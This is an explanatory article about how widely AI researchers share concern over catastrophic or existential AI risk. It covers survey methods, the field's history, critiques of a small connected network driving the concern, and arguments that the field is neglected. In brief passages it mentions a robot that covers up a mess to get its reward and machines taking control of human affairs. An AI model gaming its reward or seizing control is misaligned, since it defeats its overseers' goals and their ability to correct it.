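# Concern about catastrophic AI risk among researchers: how many share it and how much a few people shape it

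## What is being counted and how the concern began

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) causes harm on the scale of very many deaths or worse. Computer scientists have written about the possibility since the early 1950s. Since 2000 a few institutes, and later teams inside the AI companies, have worked on reducing the risk. In 2026 open letters, a resignation and a series of security incidents at the leading companies brought the subject into general news, along with the question of how many AI researchers share the concern.

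Published accounts of how many researchers share the concern range from a handful to most of the field. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, described a public debate "dominated by a few powerful voices" and found that only about 3% of the researchers they surveyed named existential risk as their greatest worry. By contrast, Jacob Coxon, who resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ...". Reports such as the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) brought his statement to a wide public. Two months later, Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, wrote that the unease was "no longer confined to a small group of safety campaigners". That claim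 appears to be based on a Cybernews poll of only 103 researchers, which Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reported in more detail.

Much of the conflict arises because they counted different things. O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers to write down the one thing that worried them most. In a survey that the research group AI Impacts published in September 2026, researchers estimated the probability of human extinction or a comparable loss of power, and 51% put it at 10% or more. A researcher who is certain that disinformation will do damage next year and sees a one-in-ten chance of extinction some day would be in the 97% in the first survey and the 51% in the second. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) makes the same point, that a person can take an extreme risk seriously while worrying about other problems day to day. Coxon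 was describing his colleagues at a few companies, whom the AI Impacts sample probably under-represents because those companies now publish less.

### Specialists, concerned researchers and public voices

A specialist is someone whose main job is to reduce catastrophic AI risk through technical research, policy work or advocacy. Counts of specialists draw on staff lists, papers and grants, and depend on who is included. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) surveyed 93 experts in AI safety and ethics and accepted anyone who described their own work that way, including independent researchers and governance staff. A count of published authors would miss many of these people.

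Having "safety" in a job title does not show that a researcher is concerned about catastrophic AI risk either. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) noted that its authors knew of no technical research agenda that discussed existential risk from AI explicitly and at length. So a researcher at the time could build a career on published safety problems without having to form an opinion about extinction.

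A concerned researcher is an AI researcher who thinks the probability of a catastrophe is not negligible, whatever they work on. Employment records don't show who believes this, so one has to ask, and the answers are hard to interpret. The essay *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* doubts that most machine-learning researchers have any settled belief that a probability would represent, so the numbers they give in surveys may mean very little. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a web page on expert opinion from If Anyone Builds It, points out that two people can give the same high figure for different reasons, one because they think the world cannot prevent a catastrophe and the other because they think it can but won't. Surveys are still useful, but these problems are reasons to put more trust in the difference between "close to zero" and "well above zero" than in the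 difference between 5% and 10%.

A public voice is a person who has stated the concern under their own name, in a letter, an article, an interview or a post. Public voices are the most visible group and the one that journalists most often mistake for the others. In July 2026, employees and executives of the large AI companies signed a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, that called for the means to slow AI development deliberately. *AI researchers urge international safeguards* (Hsiao, 2026) calls the signatories "AI researchers" in its headline and "employees and executives" in the summary underneath. Information Age's *‘Superhuman’ AI agents are actively stealing your data* refers to more than 1,250 "AI researchers". Some signatories do research and others run companies, but the total does not show the proportion of each.

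Lists of prominent people also mix these groups. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists the odds given by four men: Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel-winning AI scientist; Elon Musk, an entrepreneur; Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic; and Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team there. Only Hubinger works mainly on safety research, and Musk is not an AI researcher.

Three invented people show how far the groups can come apart.

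- Anneke trains image models for a university hospital. On an anonymous survey she puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 15%. She has never mentioned this to a colleague.
- Joel works at an AI company, where he tests whether chatbots will help a user to grow a dangerous virus. He thinks an AI-assisted outbreak could kill millions of people, and he regards human extinction as fantasy.
- Pauline presents a radio programme. She has signed two open letters and warns her listeners about extinction most weeks, but she has never done any AI research.

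Three ways of counting could each give an honest number without including any of the same people. A count from staff lists would include Joel but not Anneke or Pauline. A survey of people who publish AI papers would include Anneke, and would include Joel only if he publishes and the question allows for disasters short of extinction. A count of signatures would include Pauline.

Anneke's case also shows why silence is weak evidence in either direction. Coxon claimed that executives who choose sensible-sounding words for the press "express fear privately", as International Business Times Australia reported in *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Chris Manning, a computer scientist at Stanford, drew the opposite conclusion from the same kind of silence. *Existential risk? I don't get it*, an essay by the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng, cites him on the "large,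 quiet majority" of the AI community that simply gets on with its work. Both may be right about the people they know, but only an anonymous survey of a wide sample could show which is right about the field.

### Where a catastrophe begins

Existential risk, which is narrower than catastrophic risk, is the chance of human extinction or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term its usual meaning in 2002, applying it to outcomes that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. The best-known survey question, quoted in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026), closely follows his definition. Respondents give the probability of AI advances causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment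 of the human species". This would include a future in which everyone survives but people never again decide anything important.

There is no agreed threshold for catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from experts and practised forecasters, asked about the death of at least 10% of the world's population (more than 800 million people), according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a far lower threshold, such as more than a million deaths or more than 100 billion dollars in financial losses. Assuming business as usual, they gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk a better than 10% chance of reaching it within five years. A large enough financial crash would qualify even if nobody died, so the result is not a forecast about extinction.

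An older survey shows how much the threshold matters. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked experts in 2012 and 2013 to assume that machines would one day do most human jobs as well as a typical person, and to divide 100 percentage points among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The 29 respondents from a list of the most-cited AI authors gave an average of 8 points to existential catastrophe and 13 to "on balance bad". Participants in two conferences on human-level AI gave an average of 24 points to existential catastrophe and 12 to "on balance bad".

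Suppose an analyst calls anyone "concerned" who gives the bad outcome at least a 10% chance. If the bad outcome is existential catastrophe, a respondent with the average answers of the most-cited authors gives it 8% and does not count. If it is "bad or worse", the same respondent gives it 21% and counts. The typical conference participant counts both times, at 24% and 36%. So with the same answers, concern appears peculiar to people who attend conferences on human-level AI under the strict definition, but extends to the most-cited authors in the field under the loose one. The example somewhat exaggerates the difference, since "on balance bad" includes outcomes much milder than a catastrophe.

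The count also depends on the time period a question covers. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% was for the next decade. The question Kauk quotes has no end date, so a person can answer it with a higher figure without contradiction.

### Small is not the same as concentrated

Concentration is the share of a total that its few largest holders have, such as the top two, five or ten.

A small field can be less concentrated than a large one. In an imaginary field of 100 people who work in 20 organisations of five each, any two organisations together employ 10% of the people. In another imaginary field of 10,000 people, two companies employ 4,000 each, or 80% in total. Growth would not necessarily reduce that share. If the large field doubled and every newcomer joined one of the two companies, their share would rise to 90%.

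A claim about concentration also has to specify the total being divided, such as funding or staff. If a single donor pays for all 20 of the small organisations, the field's funding is as concentrated as it can be, although its staff is not. Papers, citations and press coverage are also separate totals, and each may be concentrated to a different degree.

Small size and concentration raise different worries. A small field may have too few people to do its work. A concentrated field, even a large one, may change direction because two or three people changed their minds, and it may repeat their mistakes. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, describe a field that is both large and concentrated. They found 20,690 authors behind 6,442 conference papers on AI safety or AI ethics, but 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of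 the connections between the safety authors and the ethics authors. That figure measures only links between the two communities, so one cannot infer from it who employs or pays them.

### From Turing to the first research agendas

The worry is older than the organisations that now work on it. *TASRA* (2023), a classification of large-scale risks from AI, begins its history with fiction by Samuel Butler in 1863 and Karel Čapek in 1920, then turns to scientists. Alan Turing, the British founder of computer science, warned in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that it is difficult to make sure the purpose people put into a machine is the one they really want.

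I. J. Good, a British statistician, added the idea of runaway improvement in 1965. A machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could build a better successor, which could then build an even better one. Good thought that the first such machine would be the last invention humanity needed to make. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) points out that he made this conditional on the machine remaining sufficiently controllable.

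In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near the field. Müller and Bostrom reprint his results on the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. Of those who answered, about half called the risk negligible, most of the rest called it substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming". The poll was small and Michie published almost no details, but it shows that a sizeable minority of at least one early sample took the possibility seriously, decades before anyone made a career of promoting the concern. In the terms set out above, there were concerned researchers and some public voices at the time, but hardly any specialists.

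Specialists were also slow to appear. *Facing AI extinction* (2023), an essay by a researcher with ten years in the field, argues that later colleagues played down the danger more for cultural and historical reasons than for scientific ones. By 2012, AI had been through several cycles of inflated promises, and the author did not think human-level AI was likely within a lifetime.

The people who first worked on the risk full-time came largely from outside academic AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer and theorist, co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. It originally aimed to speed up the development of advanced AI, but within a few years it had turned to the dangers, and it later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 to study threats to humanity's long-term survival, including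 AI. Roytburg and Miller trace the whole tradition of AI safety research to these two men. That is a fair account of the institutions, but a history of the idea would also include Wiener, Good and the respondents to Michie's poll.

More organisations followed. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) lists the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, which an astrophysicist, a philosopher and a co-founder of Skype set up in 2012, and the Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* became a bestseller that year. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter supporting research on robust and beneficial AI. Many AI scientists signed it, and Musk gave the institute 10 million dollars for such research. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) reports that most of that money had gone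 to 37 projects.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Life Institute drew up technical research priorities in 2014 and 2015. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published in 2016 by Amodei and colleagues at Google, OpenAI and two Californian universities, differed by using the everyday language of machine learning. It set out five ways a learning system can go wrong, with a cleaning robot as the running example. The robot may knock over a vase because nobody told it that vases matter (negative side effects). It may cover up a mess instead of removing it if its reward depends on seeing no mess (reward hacking). Its owners cannot inspect every move it makes (scalable oversight). It may try something disastrous while learning, such as putting a wet mop in a socket (safe exploration). Habits that were harmless in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor (distributional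 shift). A machine-learning researcher could work on any of these problems without having a view on extinction or having read Bostrom or Yudkowsky.

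## The case that a small, connected group produces the concern

Some critics think the concern looks more widespread than it is because a small, well-funded group promotes it. Their case has four premises:

1. Few AI experts believe that AI threatens humanity.
2. Those few share institutions, funders and a philosophy.
3. Their access to journalists and officials makes a minority view look like a consensus.
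4. They win attention at the expense of harms that AI already causes.

Oren Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute for AI, argued for the first premise, as did Ng and Yann LeCun, for many years the chief AI scientist at Meta. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies algorithmic bias, and Émile Torres, a philosopher who used to belong to the movement they now criticise, argue for the second and fourth. Politico reporters gathered much of the evidence for the third in 2023. One premise can be true while another is false. If a tightly connected group had persuaded most of its field, for example, the second would be true and the first false.

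### The 2016 poll of AI experts

In October 2023 LeCun told Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, that very few of their academic colleagues believed in doomsday scenarios, but he gave no figures. Ng also had no count and relied on Manning's impression of a quiet majority. Much of LeCun's case rests on his technical view that large language models cannot lead to human-level intelligence, and in 2025 he left Meta to build a different kind of system. If he is right, researchers have less reason to worry about the near future, but that does not show how many of them are worried.

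According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent an anonymous poll on Etzioni's behalf in March 2016 to 193 of its fellows, whom it honours for long and significant contributions to the field. The poll's only question was when "we" would achieve superintelligence, which it defined, following Bostrom, as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Eighty fellows (41%) replied.

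| Answer | Share | Number of fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published the result in MIT Technology Review that September, under a headline denying that experts saw superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity. More than nine in ten of the fellows thought superintelligence was over 25 years away or would never come. Etzioni considered anything over 25 years away "beyond the foreseeable horizon", and he argued that few of the fellows could therefore regard superintelligence as a threat.

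Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, attacked the second step in the same magazine. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, they pointed out that the poll had no question about danger. A person can expect superintelligence in 40 years and be very worried about it, just as people worry about the climate late in the century. Russell himself had answered Etzioni's poll with "more than 25 years", so Etzioni had counted one of the best-known worriers in the field as evidence that experts were not worried. Dafoe and Russell added that the same data would have supported the headline that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable.

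They also countered with a figure from the Müller and Bostrom survey, in which more than half of the respondents among the 100 most-cited AI authors gave at least a 15% chance to an outcome that was "on balance bad" or "extremely bad".

Dafoe and Russell were right about what the poll measured. Only the answer "never" bears on danger, since someone who thinks superintelligence impossible has no reason to fear it. Twenty fellows chose that answer, and the other 60 could have held any view about the risk. IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* remarks on how odd it is to hear AI researchers call superintelligent AI unattainable. But the rival figure is weak too. With only 29 respondents, "more than half" may mean as few as 15 people, not all of whom necessarily had a catastrophe in mind. The exchange therefore left the first premise unproven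 but did not refute it.

Etzioni replied in November 2016. He apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and agreed with his critics that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He said he still differed on many details, but did not defend treating predicted dates as evidence about danger. His position was milder than the headline. He told Inverse that malevolent AI was reasonable to think about on a scale of 50 or 100 years, but was neither urgent nor imminent.

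The argument that superintelligence is far off gets weaker as time passes. In 2020 Etzioni himself proposed some warning signs that human-level AI was close. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, notes on an internet forum, lists fully self-driving cars, AI doctors and limited versions of the Turing test, such as puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. Language models now solve those puzzles, and driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities, though only within areas their operators have chosen. The fellows who ruled out superintelligence within ten years were correct, but their poll is now more than ten years old and doesn't show what they would answer today.

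### A shared philosophy

Gebru and Torres have a different explanation for the concern. They trace it to a family of ideas that they call TESCREAL, after the initials of its seven members:

- transhumanism, the aim of radically enhancing human beings with technology
- extropianism, the first organised transhumanist movement
- singularitarianism, which expects machine intelligence to improve itself explosively
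- cosmism, which looks forward to colonising space and re-engineering the universe
- rationalism, a movement devoted to reasoning better
- effective altruism, which uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good
- longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future.

Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* transcribes a discussion with Torres and Gebru. Torres said they needed an acronym because they kept having to list the same overlapping affiliations when writing about influential people in AI. Bostrom, for example, took part in the extropian movement in the 1990s, helped to found longtermism, and ran an institute that shared offices for years with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Gebru said that more than ten years earlier, the people who talked about AI wiping out humanity were on the fringe, and many researchers laughed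 at them. Now, she said, they were at the forefront of the funding, and she could no longer do her own work without dealing with them. She gave the example of Anthropic, which had received hundreds of millions of dollars from effective altruists. Gebru (2022), in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*, had already accused the movement of driving the field's research agenda.

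In their 2024 paper in the journal First Monday, Gebru and Torres mainly criticize the attempt to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can do almost any intellectual task. They argue that this goal grew out of twentieth-century eugenics, by way of transhumanism, and that nobody can test a system for safety if it has no defined purpose. They see talk of extinction as a cover. According to the summary by Jaiswal (2025), *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they think that presenting AGI as a safety problem lets companies call themselves guardians of humanity's future while they release unsafe products and avoid responsibility for the damage. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded, makes the same charge on its page about the paper, also titled *The TESCREAL Bundle*.

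Torres and Gebru have not softened their criticism since. Torres gave Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 bestseller against building superintelligence a hostile review in Truthdig, *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*. Torres claimed there that the two do not really care whether our species dies out and would accept superintelligence under other conditions. Jacobin (2025) reported Torres's view that many Silicon Valley leaders would like digital beings to replace biological humans. In May 2026, Gebru criticised Senator Bernie Sanders for adopting "doomer" ideas from the same source, if the news aggregator behind Blockchain.News' *Timnit Gebru Critiques TESCREAL Narratives* (2026) summarised her post correctly.

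The historical links are real and the overlap in people and offices is well documented, but it is harder to show that they explain the concern. Torres says that the bundle's two camps, "doomers" and "accelerationists", want much the same future and differ mainly in how likely they think AGI is to kill everyone. Jaiswal's list of the bundle's rich backers includes both Marc Andreessen, an investor who campaigns against AI regulation, and Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who funds work on existential risk. If both camps hold the same philosophy, it cannot be what makes one of them rate the risk as high. It may explain why that camp cares so much about extinction in particular, and why its members found one another.

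Another critic, Ozy Brennan, questions in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* whether the label is informative about the people it covers. Vilaça (2026) objects that a later article, in which Torres discusses the ethics of extinction by superintelligence, generalizes about transhumanists from two texts by Bostrom. The same objection applies to any argument that generalizes from a few prominent writers to everyone grouped with them under an acronym.

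### Policy fellows in Washington

The third premise requires that a small group have a way to reach people in power. Brendan Bordelon described one in October 2023 in Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that recruits and places the fellows. Critics told Bordelon that the network's interest in long-term risks would distract Congress from more immediate rules that would restrain technology companies.

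The fellows were placed with senators who had influence over AI legislation. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young for AI legislation. Each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity, according to a passage from the Politico article quoted in The New American, a partisan magazine. Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licences for AI developers, had a fellow who came directly from OpenAI. The foundation also funded organisations outside government. Semafor's *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* reported that one of them, the Center for AI Safety, had just registered its first federal lobbyist. In a second Politico article, *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, more than half a dozen sceptical researchers said that this money was skewing how policymakers discussed AI safety.

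Lazzaro (2023) wrote in Fortune that the foundation was wielding its influence "covertly". That seems too strong, since Politico took the detail about Blumenthal's fellow from a biography on Horizon's own website. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a recommendation to donors, presents the same programme as a way to bring technical knowledge into government, and notes with approval that every fellow who had finished it stayed in public service or policy. For the critics, those continuing careers would make the influence more lasting.

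The reporting shows who funded the fellows and where they worked, but not whether any senator voted or drafted legislation differently because of them. A biosecurity fellow may never have mentioned extinction by AI. The funders also did not always favour louder warnings. A commenter on *Politico article on Open Phil Horizon fellowship and EA* cites the activist Holly Elmore, who wrote that many effective altruist institutions were unwilling to fund public campaigns for a pause in AI development because they feared losing influence with the companies. This account is second-hand, but if it is true, the funders held back some public advocacy.

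By 2025, access to the President on AI had also shifted to people who rejected the concern. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* reports that David Sacks, then the White House's lead on AI, declared that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", and that his colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. A network that could make its view look like a consensus in 2023 could no longer do so two years later, at least in the White House. This weakens the third premise as a claim about lasting power, although the premise may have been a fair description of Congress when Bordelon wrote.

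### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

In June 2023 *Nature*'s editors told readers to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. They compared warnings about extinction to a magician's sleight of hand, and argued that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. The same month Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, told an interviewer that the extinction debate was an absurd use of the public's attention (Mollman, *Fortune*, 2023). The charge is still common. In *A Pascal’s Wager for AI Doomers* (2026), Cory Doctorow calls worrying about intelligent AI a distraction at best and "a cynical marketing ploy" at worst.

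Some critics call the concern marketing, which is a different accusation from calling it a distraction. In September 2026, after Hubinger of Anthropic gave his odds of extinction, many commentators treated his post as calculated fear marketing. Anthropic was weeks from selling shares to the public at a valuation of up to $2 trillion, according to Axios. Axios thought the charge was mistaken because influential AI figures had made similar estimates for years. The charge is also hard to reconcile with the second premise, because if these people held their philosophy long before they had anything to sell, they probably mean what they say.

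The philosopher Huw Price answered the *Nature* editorial, though he is not a neutral party because he co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) argues that the larger a possible disaster, the less probable it needs to be before people should take it seriously. Dismissing such a risk therefore requires much stronger proof than investigating it. He also asks why a society cannot attend to both kinds of risk, since the same regulators will have to deal with both. But he admits that time and money are limited. The distraction claim is strongest on this point, because a principle for ranking risks does not show that attention to one won't reduce attention to another.

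That is partly a factual question, and Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested one form of it in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants. The first recruited 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. One group read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read five about AI's immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times.

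Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits in up to three ways: whether AI could cause them, how likely they were in the next ten years, and how great their impact would be. If reading about extinction distracts people from immediate harms, those who read about it should rate those harms lower than the control group did.

On the whole, the extinction headlines did not distract participants from immediate harms. The headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. In the first study, they also raised ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm by 0.18 points. The effect on immediate harm shrank in the third study and was no longer significant after correction for the number of tests. In every group, participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

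One result did suggest that extinction headlines distract from immediate harms. In the second study, people who read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though the difference fell just short of significance after correction. The third study's estimate was slightly positive, and a rough calculation from the published figures suggests that it rules out a drop of more than about 0.2 points. The experiments therefore make a large effect unlikely but can't rule out a small one.

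Some readers have drawn stronger conclusions from this than it can support. The essay *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* concludes that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. The participants read a few headlines once and answered soon afterwards, which is very different from hearing about extinction for three years. They could also rate every risk highly, since giving one a high rating did not require giving another a lower one.

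Research budgets and Senate committees' time are limited. The critics in Politico were worried about Congress, and Gebru was worried about research money. An experiment on the public cannot show whether a legislator dropped a bill on biased hiring software to work on extinction risk, or whether a doctoral student chose one topic because nobody would fund another. Finding out would require records of what funders and committees did, and a reasonable guess about what they would have done otherwise. That guess matters a great deal, because if Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation had ignored AI, it might have spent the money on malaria rather than on algorithmic bias.

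There is also some evidence that talking about extinction is a poor way to capture the public's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about extinction have failed to mobilise people for long, and that concern rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. Several of them work for organisations that want more public engagement with AI policy, so they had a practical reason to find out what works. If they are right, the fourth premise is more plausible for officials and funders than for the public.

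### What the view predicts

If a small, connected group produces the concern, we would expect few people to specialise in catastrophic AI risk, and most of them to work for organisations that depend on the same donors. This is a weak test, because few people might work on a risk even if most of their colleagues believe in it. New specialists paid by universities, governments or companies with no link to the original funders would count against the view.

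Surveys are a better test. If a small network produces the concern, it should be close to zero among researchers with no ties to that network, and it should fall as samples reach further from it. Surveys with low response rates should exaggerate the concern, because worried researchers have more reason to reply. It would be strong evidence against the view if an anonymous survey with a wide sample and a good response rate found that a large share of ordinary researchers gave a catastrophe a probability well above zero.

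If funding produces the concern, researchers should become concerned after they receive grants and lose interest when the grants end. The order of events therefore matters, as well as the largest donors' share of the funding. Researchers who became worried before anyone paid them, or who gave up income to voice their concern, do not fit this explanation.

If a small, connected group produces the concern, specialists should mostly write papers with one another, have few ties to outsiders, and learn their views through the same channels. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* lists career advice, web forums, forecasts and prize competitions among these channels, and Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes an intellectual ecosystem that developed apart from universities. Signatures on open letters should also come largely from this group. Scientists who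 built careers elsewhere and reached the same conclusion late in life would be exceptions, and more than a few of them would count against the view.

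## The case that many researchers are concerned and few work on it

People who hold the opposing view agree that few people work on catastrophic AI risk, but they deny that this shows how many believe in it. They cite surveys in which many AI researchers put the probability of catastrophe well above zero. They add that most of those researchers work on something else because careers, grants and company revenue reward other work. If both claims are true, the small number of specialists is a sign of neglect and not evidence that the risk is imaginary.

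80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on how to do good with their careers, is one of the main advocates of this view. Its *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* estimates that a few thousand people now work on major AI risks, more than the 1,100 in a 2025 count, and considers even the higher figure far too low. The organisation is not neutral, since it encourages its readers to join the field and one of its founders, the philosopher William MacAskill, helped coin the word "longtermism".

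Aschenbrenner (2023) made the case more bluntly in the essay *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, a few months before he joined OpenAI. He thought outsiders overestimated the number of specialists because everyone they followed online seemed worried about AI. He guessed that 100,000 people worldwide were working to make machine-learning systems more capable and only 300 on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

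Aschenbrenner's ratio of about 300 to 1 counts everyone in machine learning, including people like Anneke with her hospital images. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* counts only researchers who work on the most advanced AI systems, "probably under 10,000", against about 1,000 who work on alignment and control, which is roughly 10 to 1. Both ratios may be right, because they count different groups. But if the danger comes only from the most advanced systems, the lower ratio is the relevant one, and it makes "nobody" an exaggeration. Neither ratio can test Aschenbrenner's other view, that the existing alignment research was on the wrong track.

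### Why a worried researcher might stay put

A researcher who believes in a 10% chance of extinction may still go on improving image search because of what economists would call a collective-action problem. Everyone gains if enough people contribute to reducing the risk, but each contributor bears the full burden of their own contribution and gets only a tiny share of the benefit.

Suppose a researcher puts the risk at 10%, and another 1,100 specialists would together reduce it to 9% (the size of the reduction is invented). If she becomes one of the 1,100, her average share of the reduction is one percentage point divided by 1,100, or about one chance in 110,000 of preventing the catastrophe. To make the move, she may have to abandon a promising line of research, spend a year or two retraining and compete for a small number of jobs. If she cares only about her own survival, she should stay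 in her current work.

The same move looks very different to everyone else. 80,000 Hours calculates that cutting a risk to everyone's life by one percentage point is equivalent to saving about 80 million people. Her share, as one of 1,100 researchers, would be about 73,000 lives. So she and her colleagues might all prefer that 1,100 of them change field, and yet none of them might do it.

This would also help explain why so many early specialists came from effective altruism, since switching to work on AI risk makes sense mainly for people who give great weight to strangers' lives. The close ties that critics see as the source of the concern could therefore arise even if concern were common, because only an unusual group was willing to act on it.

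Universities and companies add to the neglect of AI safety. According to 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, academia is most likely to neglect new fields and those that fall between two disciplines, and AI safety was both. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* notes that people also prefer causes their peers already approve of. At an AI company, safety research needs computer chips that could otherwise go towards a better product. A company that slows down alone may lose ground to its rivals without making the world much safer. Companies may even hurry because they think a rival would be more reckless.

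Neel Nanda's career shows how much the available routes into AI safety can matter. He was a mathematics undergraduate who expected to go into finance or take a master's degree. He had heard of technical AI safety but did not necessarily see it as something he could do. 80,000 Hours introduced him to researchers and helped him find internships, and he now leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the inner workings of AI models. This is one success story, and it comes from 80,000 Hours, which takes some credit for it. A critic could also read it as a network recruiting new members, although Nanda was sceptical of longtermism when he joined.

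The collective-action problem cannot be the whole explanation, because climate change has the same problem and far more people work on it. Governments subsidise climate work, and customers buy the electricity and insulation it produces. People who argue that AI risk is neglected therefore also need to show that few institutions pay for work on it. That was easier to show in 2015 than it is now, because the large AI companies have safety teams that researchers can join without giving up an industry salary.

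### How much the next worker adds

80,000 Hours uses the small size of the field as a reason to join it. Its framework breaks down the good that one more person can do into three factors, which it multiplies together:

- **Scale**, the good that would come from solving the problem
- **Solvability**, the fraction of the problem that people would solve if they doubled the resources
- **Neglectedness**, which is higher the fewer resources the problem already receives.

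In a field of *n* people, one more person is an increase of 1/*n*. If solvability stays the same as the field grows, every doubling achieves the same amount, so going from 400 people to 800 is worth as much as going from 800 to 1,600. Total progress is then logarithmic:

progress = *k* × ln(*n*) + a constant

Here *k* reflects how tractable the problem is. The value of the next worker is the slope of this curve, *k*/*n*. When the field grows from 400 people to 1,100, that value falls from *k*/400 to *k*/1,100, a factor of 2.75. Both head counts are rough estimates. *How many people are working directly on reducing existential risk from AI?* (2023) gives a range of 200 to 1,000 around its figure of 400, so even if the 1,100 were exact, the factor could be anywhere from 1.1 to 5.5.

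80,000 Hours' scale for neglectedness takes off two points each time a field becomes ten times larger, so growth from 400 to 1,100 staff lowers the score by less than one point. But 80,000 Hours also has a rule that when staff and money give different scores, the lower score counts. A thousand staff would score 6 points, while a billion dollars a year, the figure its career guide gives for alignment and control, scores only 4. By that rule the field is about ten times less neglected than it appears from staff numbers alone, though still much more neglected than climate change, for which the guide gives 100 billion dollars.

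The case for a logarithmic curve comes largely from Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*. He considered areas made up of many separate problems, some of them thousands of times harder than others. People solve the easier ones first, so each further success takes more work. He cited, for example, the number of new drugs approved in the United States, which rose roughly in a straight line while research spending grew exponentially. A logarithmic curve would produce that pattern, although he conceded that drug research may also have slowed for other reasons.

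He also warned that the rule breaks down at the very beginning and end of a field, and AI safety is young. He cited Roland Wagner-Döbler, who found that the number of leading contributors grew logarithmically in mature scientific fields but with the square root of total contributors in new ones. It is unclear how well a count of leading contributors measures progress. *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility* gives another alternative, a flatter curve that Open Philanthropy used for donations through the charity evaluator GiveWell. The three curves give quite different answers for the same growth in staff.

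| Assumed curve | Value of the next worker is proportional to | Fall in that value from 400 to 1,100 people |
|---|---|---|
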